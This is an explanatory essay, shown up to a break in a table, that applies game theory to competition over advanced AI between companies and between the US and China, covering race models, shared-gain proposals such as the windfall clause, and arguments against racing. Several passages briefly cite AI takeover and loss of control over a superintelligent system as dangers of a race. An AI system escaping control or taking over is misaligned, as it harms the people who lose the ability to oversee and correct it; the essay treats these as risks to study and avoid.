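# When aligned objectives among major actors make cooperation over advanced AI stable

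## What aligned objectives and stable cooperation mean

Several companies and at least two governments are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and each can make the others' work slower, more expensive or riskier. Whoever is ahead can offer rivals a share in the outcome (access to the technology, a say over its use, or part of the profits), so that they lose less, or even gain, when the leader succeeds. Or the leader can try to stop them by withholding the computer chips they need, threatening retaliation, or getting so far ahead that resistance is pointless. People who study or run AI development disagree about which approach leaves the leader with less opposition, and about whether cooperation based on a shared stake would last.

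Opposition here means costly action by one actor to block, outrun or undo what another is doing. Two actors have aligned objectives to the extent that a gain for one need not be a loss for the other. This is separate from the alignment of an AI system with its users, which is what "alignment" more often means in this field. Suppression covers denial, threats and commanding leads, all of which weaken a rival's ability or willingness to oppose without changing what the rival wants.

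The major actors are the states and companies whose choices can speed up, slow down or block advanced AI. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives a fair list of the companies for late 2026: SpaceX (whose AI business makes the chatbot Grok), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. All six had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Nvidia is included because it makes the chips that the others train on. The states that matter most are the United States and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

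In practice these actors offer to cooperate and put up barriers at the same time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two governments promised more cooperation on AI, days after Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

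### Values, payoffs and facts

Rivals can share values, have compatible payoffs, or agree on the facts, and any one of these can hold without the others. (A payoff is a number for how much an actor wants an outcome, all things considered.)

The American AI companies share values, but their payoffs still conflict. On November 30, 2026, Amodei called for a power to halt dangerous development, and hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Their worries overlap a good deal. Yet a company that slows down alone still loses ground to its rivals. Amodei's company had just delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial" among firms rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times reported in *'Beyond our control'*. Altman and Brockman also don't want the rivalry to end. In OpenAI's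 *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

Washington and Beijing are closer to the reverse case. In a November 2026 speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" and described a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both governments would lose from a runaway AI agent that shut down a hospital or triggered a military alert, whatever they think of each other's political systems, so their payoffs are compatible on that narrow matter.

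Disagreement about facts can prevent a deal even when the payoffs would support one. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Two years later, Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments, and officials quietly explored reviving the talks. The simplest explanation is that they had changed their estimate of the danger without changing their values.

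*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell that shows why beliefs matter so much. Two countries dispute a territory that they cannot split. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 2 from fighting. On average, war would leave the first country with 4 and the second with 2, while a lottery for the territory with the same odds would give them 6 and 4. So even countries competing for a single prize share an interest in avoiding the losses from fighting. But the lottery works only if both accept the odds. If each country believes it would win with probability 0.8, each expects 6 from fighting, and no lottery over a prize of 10 can give both of them 6.

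### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these distinctions exact. Suppose two actors each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate (develop AI no faster than safety work can keep up) or defect (develop it as fast as possible). In each cell below, the first number is the row actor's payoff and the second is the column actor's.

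| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Coordination game:** cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Coordination game:** defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has only one. An actor gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if its rival cooperates. It gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if its rival defects. Both actors therefore defect and get 1 each. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither actor can bring it about alone.

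The coordination game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, has two such equilibria, one in which both actors cooperate and one in which both defect. An actor's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival cooperating. Cooperating yields 4*p* on average, while defecting yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so cooperating is at least as good only when *p* is at least one half. Two actors who would both rather cooperate can therefore end up racing because each doubts that the other will cooperate.

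Clifton calls the two motives for defecting greed and fear. Greed is what an actor gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the loss it avoids by defecting against a defector. In the dilemma, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the coordination game, greed is −1, so fear is the only reason to defect.

With these payoffs, a promise to cooperate isn't enough to settle a coordination game. An actor benefits from its rival's cooperation whether it plans to cooperate itself (4 rather than 0) or to defect (3 rather than 1). It would make the same promise in either case, so the rival learns very little from the promise alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Those statements may have raised each company's estimate of *p*, but an act that would put a company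 at a disadvantage if the others raced, such as delaying a training run, is better evidence that it plans to cooperate.

Researchers disagree about which game AI competition resembles, and the answer probably differs from one issue to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses, one by Katzke and Futerman and one by Young, that class the race between states as a trust dilemma, arguing that racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. In the bleaker game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players earn 2 each in a round and two careful ones earn 1 each, an ordering that game theorists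 call deadlock. Before accumulated risk is counted, those players have no common interest in restraint.

### What partial alignment does

Most proposals for aligning rivals would change their payoffs only in part. A simple way to study this is to have each actor in the prisoner's dilemma add *w* times the other's payoff to its own. The weight *w* might represent shares in the rival company, a treaty right to some of the benefits, or concern for the people on the other side. An actor counts only its own payoff when *w* = 0 and counts both equally when *w* = 1.

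Mutual cooperation is now worth 3 + 3*w* to each actor, and defecting against a cooperator is still worth 5, so greed is 2 − 3*w*. Mutual defection is worth 1 + *w* and cooperating alone is worth 5*w*, so fear is 1 − 4*w*. Fear reaches zero at *w* = 1/4 and greed at *w* = 2/3. The next table shows one weight below, one between and one above these values.

| Weight | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Best choice |
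|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect, whatever the rival does |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | The opposite of what the rival does |
| 3/4 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.75 | Cooperate, whatever the rival does |

Alignment below 1/4 changes no one's behavior, and alignment above 2/3 removes the dilemma. Between the two values, each actor prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither side randomizes its choice, the stable outcomes are those in which one side races and the other holds back, and each side wants to be the one that races. Each therefore has a reason to make an early, visible commitment to racing, which Clifton compares to a driver conspicuously throwing out the steering wheel.

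The middle range is still an improvement on the original dilemma. Suppose that at *w* = 1/2 the actors cannot agree on which of them will cooperate while the other defects, so each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. Each then cooperates two times in three, and both defect one time in nine. The average payoff, not counting any concern for the other, is about 2.6, compared with 1 in the original dilemma. The remaining risk of mutual defection is most dangerous where a single instance would be catastrophic.

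One-sided alignment is much worse for the actor that has it. If one actor has a weight of 1/2 and its rival has none, the rival defects regardless of what the first actor does. The first actor yields, which reduces opposition, but its payoff is 0 while the rival's is 5.

Whether a dilemma passes through chicken also depends on the payoffs. In a dilemma with payoffs of 3.5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, greed disappears at a weight of 1/6, long before fear does, so modest alignment turns the dilemma into a coordination game. The effect is smoother still when the game is already a coordination game. With the payoffs in the first table, a weight of 1/4 lowers the trust an actor needs to cooperate from one half to one fifth.

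Even mild hostility does the opposite. If each actor in that coordination game counts a quarter of its rival's payoff as its own loss, it no longer gains by cooperating, even with a rival certain to cooperate, and any further hostility produces a prisoner's dilemma. Models of AI races include a related quantity, enmity, which is how much worse an actor finds a rival's safe success than its own. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that companies would find it easier to hold back if they counted some of society's losses from a disaster as their own.

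### Repeated play

Rivals can also cooperate without caring about each other, provided they expect to meet again. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, each actor sees what the other did in the last round, and both cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Let *d* be the weight an actor puts on the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). An actor that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The threat to defect forever is credible because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by cooperating alone.

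That weight combines patience with the chance of a next round in which the rival can still respond. If an actor discounts the future by only 5 percent a round but sees an even chance that the contest will have ended by the next round, with one side too far ahead for the other to respond, *d* falls to about 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5, and the agreement fails. Slow detection raises the threshold, to about 0.71 if a defector can collect the payoff of 5 for two rounds before the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find both effects in a richer model, where the prospect of future racing can support restraint now and a lag in seeing a rival's internal capabilities weakens that restraint.

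An agreement that holds in this way is self-enforcing. Each party keeps it without an outside enforcer because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. AI rivals may have little choice but to rely on such agreements. No court can compel the United States or China to slow down. Courts can enforce agreements between companies, but Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that subscribers to their chatbots have sued over the September statements, claiming that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law. This is only an allegation, but a company that fears such a suit can hardly ask a judge to hold its competitors to a pact.

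### Stability and durability

Cooperation is stable if no party gains by leaving it now, given what the others are doing. It is durable if this stays true as capabilities, leaders and beliefs change. A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one, since mutual racing is stable in both of the games above.

Some agreements between Washington and Beijing look stable because they require so little of either government. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the September agreement on an emergency channel. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government gains almost nothing by abandoning an emergency channel but might gain a great deal by breaking a limit on AI development, so the channel's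 survival would be weak evidence that such a limit could survive.

Durability is the harder test, and an agreement can fail it without anyone becoming more hostile. Suppose two actors weight the next round at 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. A technical advance then raises the reward for defecting alone from 5 to 9. The threshold rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, and each actor now does better by defecting. If they foresee the advance, they may never sign. This is one form of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because both know that one of them will later be able to profit by breaking it.

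Leaders change as well. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China, and that they had shown little interest until Mythos appeared. In Shenzhen, Donald Trump said there would never be a problem in the relationship "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He had two years left in office. The payoff tables also treat a government as a single actor with fixed preferences. This is a rough assumption, as The Straits Times reported that divisions within Trump's administration were driving the latest chip curbs.

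Different judgments about these payoffs and how long they hold lead to four views of the AI competition. The first is that advanced AI will create enough wealth and security for a leader to turn rivals into partners by sharing the gains. The second is that rivals will cooperate because they face a common danger, such as losing control of their AI systems, even if nobody shares the gains. The third is that a determined rival will take whatever a leader offers and keep racing, so only deterrence or a commanding lead will reduce its opposition. The fourth is that interests can align for a time, but are likely to diverge again as power, leadership or beliefs shift, perhaps when cooperation matters most.

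## The case that larger shared gains align rivals

Rivals who expect advanced AI to make everyone far richer may see less reason to fight over who gets what. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, presented this argument in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and developed it in an essay of the same title (2024). "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto improvement" and "utopia", and describes futures that a wide range of actors would strongly prefer to the present.

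### Fixed and expanding resources

Drexler begins with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose the stock is 1 and each holds half. One can gain only what the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

If the stock now grows by 50 percent, an even division gives each actor 0.75, and both are better off. But if one of them takes 90 percent, it ends with 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what the other had before. So even though a Pareto improvement is available, each actor still has a strong reason to take most of the stock and to fear that the other will.

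If the stock grows from 1 unit to 1,000, an actor that takes 90 percent ends with 900 and leaves the other with 100, which is 200 times the half unit the other held originally. Even a very lopsided division makes both much richer.

Drexler compares these outcomes using logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources is worth the same. On this scale, half of the thousandfold total is worth about 10 doublings of an actor's original holding, and 90 percent of it is worth about 10.8. An actor that accepts an even split therefore gets 10 doublings without fighting, and fighting for the 90 percent share would add only about 0.8 more.

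Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk." An actor that tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance, and it could lose more in the resulting conflict than it hoped to gain. Drexler concludes that each actor does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair, though not necessarily equal.

The actors also have to understand all this in advance, because only abundance they expect when they choose their policies can align them. Drexler's essay gives about 3.5 percent a year as the usual rate of world economic growth. At that rate a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. The argument therefore works only if AI brings the expansion within the period that a single policy decision covers.

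### When a grab is worth the risk

Drexler makes his case with diagrams, but it can also be put into numbers. Suppose two actors each start with half of the resources, and the total grows *k*-fold. An actor can accept half of the new total or try for 90 percent. If the attempt fails, it falls back to its starting level.

Accepting half multiplies the actor's resources by *k*, a gain in log utility of ln *k*. A successful grab multiplies them by 1.8*k*, a gain of ln(1.8*k*). The difference is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever *k* is. As the world gets richer, the extra utility from a successful grab therefore stays the same, but the actor puts a larger gain at stake. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds ln *k* / ln(1.8*k*), which rises from 41 percent for a 50 percent expansion to 92 percent for a thousandfold one.

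These figures depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra resources declines. With linear utility, where every unit is worth the same, the required chance of success is (*k* − 1)/(1.8*k* − 1), which never rises much above one half. If utility levels off instead, the required chance approaches certainty as *k* grows. The last column of the table defines utility as 1 minus the ratio of an actor's old holding to its new one, so doubling its resources is worth 0.5 and no amount of wealth is worth more than 1.

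| Growth in total resources | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Utility that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| 10-fold | 53% | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000-fold | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Drexler admits in a footnote that log utility doesn't quite fit his argument. He compares an increase in annual income from $100,000 to $200,000 with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic scale treats the two differences as equal, but most people on $100,000 would care much more about the first difference. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the person's circumstances when judging it, and that someone looking ahead to a vast windfall sees little difference between a large share and a very large one. In effect, he believes the right-hand column is closer to the truth.

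That is plausible for a person's consumption, but less clearly true of a government that wants resources to outspend a rival's military, or of a company whose investors want the highest possible return. The linear column may describe them better, and in that column, once the prize has grown tenfold, further growth does little to discourage a gamble.

The footnote also stresses that decision-makers in effect face a single step. This matters because a thousandfold expansion is the same as about seventeen successive expansions of 50 percent. An actor that enters each of these with an equal share, and looks only at the next one, needs a 41 percent chance of success every time. If leaders still judged rapid growth year by year, the temptation would stay roughly where it is today.

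More fundamentally, the result depends on what an actor loses if a grab fails. In the test above, a failed grab forfeits the whole expansion. Suppose instead that the expansion happens anyway and the failed grabber ends up with 10 percent of the new total. Under log utility, the required chance of success is then ln 5 / ln 9, or 73 percent, for every value of *k*, so the size of the expansion does not affect the decision. Larger gains discourage a grab only to the extent that fighting would destroy those gains or shut the loser out of them. A war that wrecked chip factories and data centers would do so, but a commercial race that ended with one company ahead and the economy booming would not.

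### Enmity in a race

Even without a war, a race can destroy the gains if the winner deploys an unsafe system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this danger. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

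A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − 0.2. The runner-up would then get a payoff of about *s* − 0.2, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *es* is at most 0.2. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking worthwhile is 0.2/*e*, capped at 1. This matches the paper's general result that the leader's safety is its lead divided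 by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | None | 1 | 0.8 |

For a leader deciding between alignment and suppression, only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so cutting enmity to a fifth does as much for safety as making the lead five times longer. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enters the calculation. The leader can therefore be as selfish as it likes, provided its rival doesn't mind losing very much. The runner-up's stake in the leader's success benefits both of them, whereas in the one-shot dilemma described earlier, an actor that cared about an indifferent rival lost out.

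The race model takes enmity as given, and Drexler's argument supplies a reason for it to fall. Suppose that the winner takes 90 percent of a *k*-fold expansion and the loser gets 10 percent, while a disaster returns both to their starting levels. Measured in log utility, enmity is then ln 9 / ln(1.8*k*). It is 0.76 for a tenfold expansion and 0.29 for a thousandfold one. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 74 percent to 32 percent, even though the division remains grossly unequal. (For an expansion of only 50 percent the loser would be poorer than before and would prefer the disaster, a degree of enmity that the paper leaves aside.)

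Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger depends on the number of teams and what they know. The next table shows the average risk of disaster under their formulas when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It compares teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
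|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row here, mainly because it makes a close second more likely. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants. In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own position, because they can't tell whether they need to gamble. Once they do know it, learning the other teams' positions can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and on how much capability matters.

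The paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. Its exact percentages deserve little weight, because in its model each team chooses its safety level once and cannot catch up later, and because no one has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing or between OpenAI and Anthropic. The more reliable lesson is that whatever makes losing more tolerable gives the leading team more room to be careful.

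### Ways to share the gains

If rivals can divide the prize, leaders have good reason to prefer a mutual promise to share it over a one-sided one. In the worst row of the earlier table, enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2. If only the leader promises the runner-up a share, the race gets safer as the share grows, but the leader's expected payoff stays at 0.2 because the share it gives up offsets its gain from safety. Full safety then requires a promise of 80 percent. If both promise the same share to whichever of them loses, 44 percent is enough for full safety, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 0.56.

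In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed a pledge that companies could sign before anyone wins, committing them to give up a share of their profits if those profits become very large. The money would go to good causes, not to the losing companies. Under the report's illustrative rates, a signatory would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. In the report's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion.

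The cost today is low because such profits are unlikely, and the report lists several possible benefits to the company. A pledge could win goodwill from customers, help recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and make governments less inclined to seize or heavily tax the company. A foreign government would also have a direct reason to leave the company alone if its citizens stood to receive some of the money.

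O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with inequality and lost jobs. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to the Armstrong model to study its effect on a race. The winner donates a share *τ* of the prize. "Donation enmity", *e_wc*, measures how much a company dislikes the causes that receive the money, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge multiplies the enmity between companies by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τe_wc*), because the loser minds the winner's donations less than the winner's profits.

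With the rates in the 2020 report, this effect is small. A company whose profits are 2 percent of world product would give away about 10 percent of them. If donation enmity is 0.4, that lowers enmity from 1 to 0.94, and with a lead of 0.2 the risk of disaster falls from 80 percent to 79 percent. Even a company whose profits equaled world product would give away only 47 percent of them, which would lower the risk to 69 percent, while a company would have to pledge 87 percent of its profits to eliminate the risk.

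Even the leader would gain from making the pledge. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.65, because most of a safe prize, given to causes it can tolerate, is worth more to it than all of a prize it will probably never collect. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. In a middling case with two companies and enmity of 0.5, they do better by pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is at most about 0.4. The pledge binds only if every competitor signs, so no company has to commit first.

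Companies usually prefer having the pledge even after they learn who is ahead. The exception is a company so far ahead that it can already choose full safety. This company has the most to share, but a pledge would cost it money and bring it no benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves raised the worry that a company might not honor its promise after making such enormous gains.

Governments can offer more than money. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the inputs to AI (such as computing power and data), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. They suggest that leading states could make access conditional on following safety rules, and that less racing is one possible result. But they warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or intensify competition.

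The Armstrong model shows why the form of sharing matters. Money lowers the runner-up's enmity without reducing the leader's head start. Computing power or technical knowledge may also lower enmity, but it helps the runner-up catch up. If a gift of chips halves both the enmity and the lead, the risk of disaster does not change. Access to a finished system, on terms the leader can revoke, probably falls somewhere between money and chips.

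Most proposals direct the benefits to countries that are not in the race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats resource sharing as an incentive for states that are not at the frontier to join a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated international management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips, with support for developing countries. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues for financing, technical support and infrastructure so that poorer regions can use advanced AI at all. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists ways to raise the money, including royalties, treaties on dividing taxable profits, and internationally governed funds.

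There are good reasons to do these things, but they don't make China more comfortable with an American victory, or the United States more comfortable with a Chinese one. They may even make each side less comfortable. Dennis and colleagues note that a leading state could use benefit sharing to win partners who help it enforce export controls, which would align third parties in order to suppress a rival. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also observe that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.

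Some proposals would give rivals a financial stake in each other's success. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and sell shares widely across the world. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* explains that foreign governments could buy these shares. A government that owned a large part of its rival's leading company would lose money by sabotaging it. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says that he doesn't hold it with great conviction. Staying close to existing practice helps because investors already understand property rights, but many shares are not currently sold across the political divide between rivals, and the model would require that they be.

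Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and proposes a joint project with a monopoly on developing AGI. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the consortium through which many countries shared a satellite network. It is partly meant to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. In the race model, a merger removes competitors instead of making them friendlier, and would work best if the closest rival joined. A project that excluded China would still face a major rival.

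### Status, power and disbelief

More wealth cannot give two actors what they want if both want to be first. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits goal alignment, but he thinks abundance weakens this limit because people could keep their present rank while everyone's standard of living rose enormously. In the talk he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest had only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy actors who want to keep their rank, but not a challenger who wants to move up or a leader who fears being overtaken, and both descriptions fit the present rivalry over AI fairly well. In the earlier test, a failed grab returned both sides to equal holdings. An actor that cares only about relative gains would lose nothing from that outcome, so any chance of success would tempt it.

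Power over others is a harder problem, because a rival's wealth can pay for weapons, surveillance or interference. Suppose a runner-up's enmity is 1, of which 0.6 comes from lost income and 0.4 from fear of what the winner could do to it. Sharing income perfectly would still leave enmity at 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster would then be 50 percent.

Drexler concedes in his essay that the value people place on power "remains problematic". He answers that one actor's greater resources need not threaten another's security, because advanced technology could make defense reliable even between unequal powers. In a 2018 talk, he described systems so clearly defensive that they would offer a way out of the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like preparations for attack. If such systems existed, they would remove much of the fear that sharing income does not address.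 But Drexler treats the details of security as beyond the essay's scope, and in the talk he said that absolute defensive stability was technically realistic but not yet credible to policymakers. This is the weakest part of his case for states deciding how to respond to a rival today.

The abundance itself can also be realistic without being credible. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so a government can reasonably doubt that a thousandfold expansion is coming. This doubt lowers the chance of success an actor needs to justify a grab. Under log utility, an actor sure of the thousandfold expansion needs a 92 percent chance, while one that gives it a 10 percent chance and otherwise expects 50 percent growth needs only 64 percent.

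Drexler doesn't expect to persuade governments of the full prospect in advance. He suggests starting with milder versions that officials can already discuss, such as very cheap solar power and large-scale automation. He also suggests using informal talks to draft agreements that would suit the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and the rural poor alike. When events discredit the old assumptions, which he calls a "hard shove" from reality, leaders would already have a worked-out alternative.

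This kind of preparation requires few resources and would be valuable if the shock came while rivals were still roughly level. But the shock could come at a much worse time, because the breakthroughs most likely to convince governments that abundance is near are also likely to show them who is winning. In the Armstrong model, a close runner-up that knows this is tempted to gamble.

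## The case that shared danger aligns rivals

A government may slow down if it sees that a reckless race threatens its own survival, even if it dislikes its rival and would gain nothing from the rival's success.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, direct this argument at people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make a race extremely dangerous.

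One danger is war. If superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this danger only if the rival didn't understand the threat, didn't know about the project, or held off because it expected to win the race. But a rival that didn't understand the threat wouldn't be racing, a project of that size is hard to hide, and if the rival expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. The rival could also use spies to steal the leader's work, which would erase the lead, and if that failed, it would have more reason to attack.

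Another danger is that a country could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies, which would then threaten the country itself. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if control held, the few people in command of the system could dominate their own country and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

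These dangers don't automatically stop a government from racing. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, they will build it. They would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

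Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, the coordination game introduced earlier. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Their table swaps these last two payoffs, which contradicts their description of the game.) With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

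### Danger to a country that races alone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in three steps in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, then change one payoff at a time. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
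| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They count five dangers: AI takeover, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of institutions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Learning how to make AI follow its users' intentions would directly address only takeover. They add that a race would undermine safety research, because tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

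Counting these dangers makes a two-sided race worse, but it doesn't change what either country should do. A country still gets a payoff of 4 from racing instead of 3 if its rival is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. If the payoff from mutual racing fell below 0, the game would become chicken, and each country would try to be the only one racing. So shared danger aligns rivals only if it also threatens a country that races alone.

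Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the reward for racing alone for a different reason. They doubt that a small lead would bring dominance, because a leader might need to be many steps ahead and because well-resourced states can probably steal the leader's models. Racing alone is then only as good as mutual restraint, but racing is still the better choice for a state with even the slightest doubt about its rival. The game becomes a coordination game only in the last row, where cooperation and deterrence make mutual restraint safer and more valuable.

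### How much trust caution requires

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Recklessness by either country endangers both, so both lose *c* if either accelerates.

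The next table uses *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3.

| Shared cost | Both cautious | Accelerate alone | Cautious alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
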